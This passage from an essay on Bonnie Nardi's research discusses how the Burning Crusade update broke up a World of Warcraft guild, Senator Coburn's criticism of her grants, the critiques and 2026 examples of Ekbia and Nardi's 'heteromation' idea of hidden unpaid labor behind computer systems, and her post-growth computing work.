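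About 20 percent of Scarlet Raven's members were female, including a chef, a veterinarian and several graduate students. Nardi cites a 2005 study by Kennedy in which women who played the shooting game Quake said they liked its athleticism, coordination and risk. So the pleasure of mastery is not limited to men, but this does not explain why four-fifths of the guild was male.

### How an update broke up a guild

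In January 2007 the game's maker, Blizzard Entertainment, released an expansion called The Burning Crusade. It had new places to explore and much better equipment, so players abandoned the old dungeons, which had admitted groups of 20 or 40. Players needed equipment from Karazhan, a ten-person dungeon, before they could move on to the new 25-person dungeons. A few weak players did no great harm in a group of 40, but in Karazhan everyone had to perform, and the group needed the right mix of characters.

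Scarlet Raven split as its skilled players preferred to raid with one another. They got better equipment, which made them even less willing to take anyone else, and the others fell behind. When the leading players were ready for the larger dungeons, they no longer had enough capable guildmates to fill a group. Some of the best left for stricter guilds, and within three months Scarlet Raven gave up 25-person raids. It later dissolved. In Engeström's terms, the expansion had created a contradiction between a guild's two purposes, making progress in raids and supporting its members.

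Nardi concludes that software rules can shape what people do more strongly than many researchers admit. She draws on Jannis Kallinikos, who complained that scholars of technology celebrate users' clever workarounds and neglect the system that made them necessary. Her example is another game, Lineage, in which strong players kept killing beginners and guilds organized patrols to stop them. The researcher Constance Steinkuehler saw players and rules as stabilizing the game together. Nardi replies that the designers could have ended the killing with a few lines of code but chose not to, and the patrols did not change the rule that allowed it.

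The argument is persuasive about Scarlet Raven, and European players told Nardi similar stories. But although the rules discouraged the guild's best players from slowing down to help the rest, they could still have done so. Nardi says they didn't because it would have spoiled the point of the game. It is also doubtful how much of this power belongs to software, because Blizzard's designers wrote the rules. They apparently wanted to open raiding to small guilds, and one small guild Nardi played in did enjoy Karazhan. She had no access to the company, so she had to infer its reasons from the game, its forums and its public events.

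Nardi does not think fixed rules are bad in themselves, since they also preserve good design. Players could complain on Blizzard's forums, and later updates showed that the company had listened. Still, this picture is much less hopeful than the one in *Information Ecologies*. The members of Scarlet Raven knew their local setting intimately and cared about it, but Blizzard made the decision that mattered most.

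### Senator Coburn's complaint

Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, objected to public funding for such research. OC Weekly reported that his 2008 list of wasteful spending included a $100,000 grant to study World of Warcraft. His "Wastebook 2010" ranked research on the game sixth among 100 projects. Sforza (2010), in *UCI 'World of Warcraft' research squandered $3 million, critic says*, quotes the Wastebook: "Most people have to work for a living. Others get to play video games."

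The sums in the press differ because there were two grants. Nardi's own was for $100,007 (National Science Foundation, 2008), which newspapers rounded down. New University's *UC Irvine Gets Grant to Study World Of Warcraft* (2008) says it supported a study of creative collaboration among players by Nardi and her doctoral student Yong Ming Kow. The other grant, for $3 million, went to a team of five under Walt Scacchi that included Nardi. UC Irvine's *UCI receives $3 million to study how gaming technologies can improve workplace collaboration* (2009) says its purpose was to find out how games and virtual worlds could help organizations work together.

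The smaller grant began in September 2008, only weeks before the fieldwork for *My Life as a Night Elf Priest* ended, so Coburn's report was mostly wrong to present the book as that grant's findings. Intel had paid for Nardi's research in China, and she needed no grant to start playing, which cost $50 for the game and $14 a month.

Scacchi called a place on the list "a sign of distinction and a compliment". In 2011 Nardi, Nicole Ellison and Cliff Lampe wrote a "Response to Coburn Report". The title doesn't specify which report they meant, and Coburn issued another that May, about the National Science Foundation itself (Office of Senator Tom Coburn, *Dr. Coburn Releases New Oversight Report Exposing Waste, Mismanagement*, 2011).

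Coburn had also asked whether such projects were a priority for a government deep in debt, and that question remains even after the sums are corrected. The foundation argued that young people would carry habits from multiplayer games into their jobs and military service, so it was worth knowing how those games encouraged creativity. That is a reasonable hope, but Nardi could not test it through her fieldwork in Azeroth because she did not study the players at their jobs.

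## What does Nardi say about automation, AI and economic growth?

In *On the Margins of the Machine*, Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015) point out that video game players do much of the work of writing documentation, training newcomers, settling disputes and building software that extends the game, which benefits the companies that own the games. Nardi had spent three years among such players. She and Hamid Ekbia came to see this work as one example of a much larger category of labor that computer systems depend on and that costs their owners little or nothing.

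Ekbia, a professor of informatics and cognitive science at Indiana University, had written a critical book about AI in 2008. He and Nardi introduced the term "heteromation" in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014), contrasting it with automation. An automated system excludes people at nearly every point, while a heteromated system cannot work unless its users perform critical tasks. Ekbia and Nardi argued that technology was shifting from automation to heteromation, which was bringing back many of the people whom automation had driven out.

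Their cases included social media and two games. In League of Legends, players reported one another for bad behavior and judged the reports, and an algorithm chose the punishment, so the company could discipline players without hiring many moderators. In Foldit, players work out how proteins fold. They were unpaid, but their work was not entirely hidden, since a 2010 article in *Nature* lists "Foldit players" among its authors.

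By 2015 Ekbia and Nardi had a four-step account of how such systems come about. First, a company promises to automate some activity. The technology then proves inadequate, so people do the remaining work as users, customers or low-paid workers. Finally, nobody acknowledges or rewards that work.

### How the mechanism works

The 2017 book *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* defines heteromation by who profits from the free or low-cost labor, whereas the 2014 paper emphasized who does the critical task. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but not always.

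Heteromation works by including people, keeping them engaged and controlling them invisibly. A social network, for example, admits almost anyone, keeps users active with likes and follows, and sells advertisers access to the audience their posts attract. Software, rather than a supervisor, determines what users can do and see. The company also saves the cost of scheduling, training and disciplining a workforce.

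Ekbia and Nardi list three reasons why people take part: social and emotional rewards, pay, and coercion. Coercion can be mild, as when a shop leaves its customers no convenient alternative to self-service. Ekbia and Nardi also sort the labor itself into five kinds:

- Communicative labor, such as posting on social media.
- Cognitive labor, including microwork (small online tasks paid by the piece) and self-service.
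- Creative labor, such as making things for games or writing fiction online.
- Emotional labor, which is often hidden inside a paid job.
- Organizing labor, such as the work of volunteers in citizen science.

They draw on Karl Marx, whose ideas also underlie activity theory, to explain why companies want all this. Marx held that only human labor creates value. A firm that replaces workers with machines gains an advantage until its rivals do the same, and then they all have less labor to profit from. Heteromation lets firms avoid this problem by adding a great deal of labor at almost no cost. Blunden (2017), in a favorable review, agreed that it seemed to mark "a new stage in the development of capitalism".

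Few economists outside the Marxist tradition accept that theory of value, but people who reject it can still ask who profits when people write restaurant reviews without pay.

The mechanism may also be older than computer networks. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, recount Michael Burawoy's study of a machine shop where workers turned their production quotas into a game. They enjoyed beating the quotas, and this kept them producing for the company. The shop's workers were at least employed and paid for what they produced, unlike most people who post on social media.

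Qin and Cheon complain that research on computers at work has mostly looked at how colleagues coordinate and has neglected relations between workers and owners. That is a fair description of Nardi's own spreadsheet studies. She described how Betty and Buzz shared their knowledge but did not ask how the company divided the proceeds, which became the main question in *Heteromation*.

### Microwork, banking kiosks and a robot seal

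On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the standard example of microwork, companies post small tasks, such as labeling an image, and people anywhere do them for small payments. In *Automation and Heteromation* (May 2017), Nardi and Ekbia put the workers' earnings at about $2.00 an hour and added that many needed the money for basic living expenses. That figure is more than nine years old, so it is a poor guide to what such work pays in 2026.

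Financial need is not the only reason people work on Mechanical Turk. Nardi co-wrote a study of the platform's workers, "Not Just in it for the Money". She also co-chaired the committee for Silberman (2015), *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work*, a dissertation about the platform.

Lilly Irani, who has studied Mechanical Turk for years, says *Heteromation* neglects research on race and gender. Her review, *What is digital labor and how does it change us?* (2021), is otherwise favorable. Early computing gave scientists the credit and treated the human "computers" who did their calculations as mere translators, and Mechanical Turk revives this arrangement. Companies tend to regard work as menial when women or racial minorities do it.

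The omission also affects the account of why people participate. Irani cites Lisa Nakamura's research on Black women who report their own harassment on Twitter. These women do unpaid moderation for the company, but hardly for emotional satisfaction. Ekbia and Nardi could call this coercion, but that would not explain why the burden falls on these women in particular. They would have needed the research Irani recommends to explain that.

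Banks in Brazil placed "self-service" kiosks in shops and offices to reach people far from a branch. Many customers cannot use them alone, so shop owners and internet cafe workers find out what the customer wants, enter it correctly, fix the machine and often give advice about other matters. In Irani's summary, the helpers receive no share of the value they create for the bank. They say they help out of civic feeling and because they value their relationships with their neighbors.

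This is probably the book's best case, because the company and the benefit are identifiable and the system would fail without the people involved. Nardi would once have called the shopkeeper a keystone species, and the new term adds the question of payment. It would help to know whether a kiosk also brings the shop more customers, which would be a form of compensation.

The third case is Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to touch and sound. Nursing homes use it with dementia patients, and several studies have found that it improves mood and reduces stress. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, has said that Paro "acts autonomously". But Chang, Šabanović and Huber observed that residents of an American nursing home often ignored the robot, or preferred the television, until staff or relatives encouraged them. A therapist asked questions, demonstrated the robot and adapted the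 approach to each resident.

Ekbia and colleagues conclude that Paro is never really autonomous, because it always needs a person to make it useful. The field observations support this, at least for that nursing home, but they are weaker evidence of exploitation. The therapist was presumably paid, and Irani notes that caregivers also used the robot to take a break from the work of interacting with residents. Exploitation would be much clearer if a nursing home bought Paro to employ fewer caregivers and left the remaining ones to run the sessions as well.

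The paper makes a similar argument about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owners have to move furniture and rescue it when it gets stuck. O'Hara replies in a review, *Pity the Poor Engineer*, that people also tidy up before a human cleaner comes, and nobody thinks the cleaner is exploiting them. I find this convincing. The Roomba fits the 2014 definition because it needs human help, but the person who moves the chairs gets the main product of that help, a clean floor.

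### Is self-checkout unpaid work?

Ekbia and Nardi regard the self-checkout machine as a way to make customers do a cashier's job for free. Spinuzzi (2020), in *Reading :: Heteromation*, suggests instead that stores used to include the cashier's service in the price of groceries because they had no other way to make sure people paid. The machine lets stores separate the two, so shoppers willing to scan their own groceries no longer need to buy the service. Drivers make the same choice when they fill their own tanks because the gas is cheaper.

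Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a cashier costs the store $20 an hour and takes three minutes over a basket of groceries, which makes $1.00 per basket. At the machine the shopper needs five minutes, two more than before, and values that time at $15 an hour, or 50 cents. The machine and the employee who watches over it cost the store 30 cents per basket, so the store saves 70 cents. It can keep this money or take some of it off the price:

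| Price cut per basket (illustrative) | Result for the shopper | Result for the store |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | gains 10 cents | gains 10 cents |
| 50 cents | breaks even | gains 20 cents |
| 10 cents | loses 40 cents | gains 60 cents |
| none | loses 50 cents | gains 70 cents |

With a price cut of 60 cents, Spinuzzi is right and the shopper has made a good bargain. With no price cut, Ekbia and Nardi are right and the shopper has worked two minutes for the store without pay. Much also depends on the shopper. Spinuzzi was writing in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and might have paid extra to avoid standing near a cashier. As Spinuzzi says, one would have to separate and examine the actual costs to settle the matter, and the book doesn't do so. (The table leaves out the cashier, who loses three minutes of paid work in every row.)

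More broadly, Spinuzzi objects that self-checkout, social media and Mechanical Turk are too different to support a single argument, and that Ekbia and Nardi needed to show that all of them count as labor. Berg (2017), reviewing *Heteromation* for the *International Labour Review*, begins with two American lawsuits that raised similar questions. In one, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano alleged that the second image users had to type out in Google's reCAPTCHA security test served no security purpose and gave Google free transcription. In the other, Yelp reviewers claimed the minimum wage for their time.

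Ekbia and Nardi's term covers everything from typing a word to holding a job. This breadth helps them find neglected cases such as the Brazilian kiosks, but it makes the term a poor guide to who should be paid, because a court has to draw a line somewhere in that range.

### The "false battle" between AI and people

In their 2017 article, Nardi and Ekbia applied the idea to a public argument about jobs. Steve Mnuchin, then the US Treasury secretary, had dismissed the prospect of AI replacing American workers as far off. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared this to denying climate change. The McKinsey Global Institute had estimated that in about 60% of occupations, at least 30% of the activities could be automated. It added that the gains would come only if people worked alongside machines.

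Nardi and Ekbia replied that people were already working alongside machines, for little or no pay. They called the debate "a false battle between AI and people", because the important change was in the terms of labor. Companies were getting work done without taking on an employer's obligations, such as social security and workers' compensation. Nardi and Ekbia asked whether people whose labor supports a company should have a share in governing it. On a smaller point, they asked why Yelp would not remember how a user likes to sort reviews.

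Ekbia and Nardi did not deny that machines replace workers. In *From Form to Content* (2018), they described how algorithms had extended automation from repetitive physical processes to tasks that used to need a human mind. The software collects data about people or things, finds patterns, sorts them into categories and then uses the categories to influence their behavior. Ekbia and Nardi thought this worked fairly well for finding new uses for existing drugs and less well for matching people on dating sites.

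Ekbia and Nardi's main example of the harm was Uber. Its drivers supplied their own cars, bore the risks and received no benefits, and the company planned to replace them with automated vehicles. Ekbia and Nardi feared that millions of drivers might lose their livelihoods, so by their own account, a taxi driver's battle with AI could turn out to be real. They also quoted George Caffentzis's remark that capitalists want both to get rid of demanding workers and to exploit as many workers as possible. This remark describes Ekbia and Nardi's position better than the phrase "false battle" does.

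Ekbia and Nardi say that automation and algorithms are not inherently harmful. They ask why companies so often use them in ways that damage social life.

### Hidden labor in 2026

Nardi has made no known public statements on generative AI, AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI, so the following comparisons with evidence from 2026 are not hers.

Venezuelan data workers fit the idea of heteromation closely. Julián Posada describes them in the book *Platform Extractivism*, which Hendrix (2026) discusses with him in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. Around 2019, a colleague's analysis of web traffic showed surprisingly heavy use of data-work platforms from Venezuela, whose economy was collapsing. Posada then studied these workers, who were paid by the task to label data for training AI systems. Their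 work is hidden, badly paid and essential to the product. But economic desperation seems to explain their participation much better than the subtle social media rewards that interested Ekbia and Nardi. Posada argues that similar terms of work are now spreading to doctors and lawyers.

Robotics laboratories fit less well. In *Behind the Curtain*, Miller (2026) reports on a year spent with the developers of a humanoid robot. At one demonstration, a speaker asked a robot for a hug and got one, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling the robot out of the audience's sight. At a race, four engineers steered and supported a robot, and the robot got all the applause. Repairs could take two weeks, and the engineers thought this work too ordinary to mention.

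The developers' labor was invisible, but they were skilled people working on their own project, not users working for a company for free. Miller concludes that the autonomy in the headlines is a performance and "not a real feature". That may be true of those demonstrations, but a year in one laboratory can't show that it is true of all machines. A robot that needs a hidden operator today also may not need one after its next update.

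Office workers now do something similar when they check what AI produces. In a paper led by Yogesh Dwivedi, he and his colleagues call this "botsitting", the unplanned and often unnoticed work of verifying and correcting AI output. In the post *Botsitting*, co-author Crick (2026) cites a survey in which 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, checking their output and fixing errors.

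That would be 16% of a 40-hour week. But the survey comes from Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, and Crick warns that respondents were estimating their own time and may have understood the question differently. The total probably includes checking that employers had planned for, which would not be botsitting in the paper's sense. It also does not measure how much time the AI saved. Botsitting does follow the four steps of 2015 rather well: a promise, a shortfall, people who make up for it and a lack of recognition. Most of these people are presumably salaried, however, so the question of pay is mainly whether their employers allow time for the work.

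This hidden work does not show that AI leaves the number of jobs unchanged. The data workers, engineers and office staff still have work, so we cannot learn from their experience how many other people have lost jobs to AI. Even if AI creates as much work of this hidden kind as the work it removes, we have no reason to think that the person who loses a job will be the one paid to label data, or would want to be.

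### Computing within limits

Nardi has described her interests in political economy, games and the long-term sustainability of the planet as "all related". In the last chapter of *Heteromation*, she and Ekbia imagine a society that takes food, housing and care out of the market. They favor a basic income, a culture of repair, and automation as long as capitalists do not control it. They draw on the French thinker André Gorz, who wanted people to work less and consume less.

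O'Hara objects that many people already live this way because they are unemployed, and that they tend to be miserable. O'Hara also finds no plan for getting from the present economy to the ideal one. Irani complains that the chapter answers economists and business writers but ignores social movements already fighting for democratic control of technology. The book calls indigenous resistance "disconnected" and "doomed", but Irani points to the Standing Rock protest against an oil pipeline, which built alliances well beyond the tribe, and to the Tribal Digital Village, a project in which indigenous communities create their own technology infrastructure.

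Nardi was also a founding member of Computing within LIMITS, an international series of workshops on computing in a world with finite resources. The eighth workshop took place in 2022. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) cites two papers from the series alongside Nardi's later work, one on information systems in a future of lower growth and the other on strategies for "degrowth computing".

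That later work is about post-growth. *Post-growth HCI* (Sharma, Tuli and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal that Nardi co-wrote, defines the term by three ideas: rich countries should stop pursuing growth; poorer countries should develop in their own ways, using local production and knowledge; and the world as a whole should reach a steady state, with a constant flow of materials through the economy. The proposal holds human-computer interaction partly responsible for growth because the field makes digital products easier to use and therefore easier to sell.

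Sharma and colleagues describe two alternatives. Members of eReuse.org each contribute at least one device to a common pool, then use and repair the pool's devices without buying them. The "approximate internet" offers a good-enough service that works intermittently, partly to remind users that resources are finite. Sharma and colleagues admit that designers at profit-making companies may find it hard to work this way.

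The fullest statement is *Post-growth Human-Computer Interaction* (Sharma, Kumar and Nardi, 2024), which advises designers to learn some economics, take part in policy-making and be willing to "undesign" harmful technology. Three consecutive CHI conferences rejected the paper, which took four years to publish. Sharma, Kumar and Nardi answered their reviewers' objections in *Interactions* (2025), the field's magazine.

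Nardi and her co-authors answer the charge that post-growth is too radical by saying that moderate measures will not be enough. Their strongest evidence is a review of 835 studies, which concluded that cleaner growth alone cannot deliver large, rapid cuts in resource use and emissions, and that people will also have to consume less. They also cite the pandemic as proof that societies can change quickly, but most people expected that emergency to end.

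Other reviewers had called the idea too idealistic. Sharma, Nardi and Kumar point to Bolivia, which gave nature legal rights in 2010, and to New Zealand, which made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. These laws are real achievements, but neither country gave up economic growth to pass them. The article also reports that 70% of Americans consider environmental protection more important than growth. People can sincerely hold that view and still be unwilling to accept a lower income.

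The third objection was that post-growth is regressive. They reply that it would bring less consumption but more equality, health and democracy, with a basic income and public services to protect the poor. That partly answers O'Hara, because a planned reduction in work with a guaranteed income differs from a recession. But governments would have to pay for that income out of an economy that was no longer growing. Higher taxes on wealth, which they also propose, could cover some of the cost, though they do not estimate how much.

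The article treats indigenous ideas very differently from the 2017 book. It names the African philosophy of ubuntu, the South American *buen vivir* and Indigenous sovereignty in North America as sources of post-growth thought, and says that people still live by such philosophies. The article, which Nardi co-wrote, is much closer to what Irani had asked for in her review, though the review may not have influenced it. The group has since turned to teaching, the subject of its workshop at the 2026 CHI conference, according to the website Post-Growth HCI.
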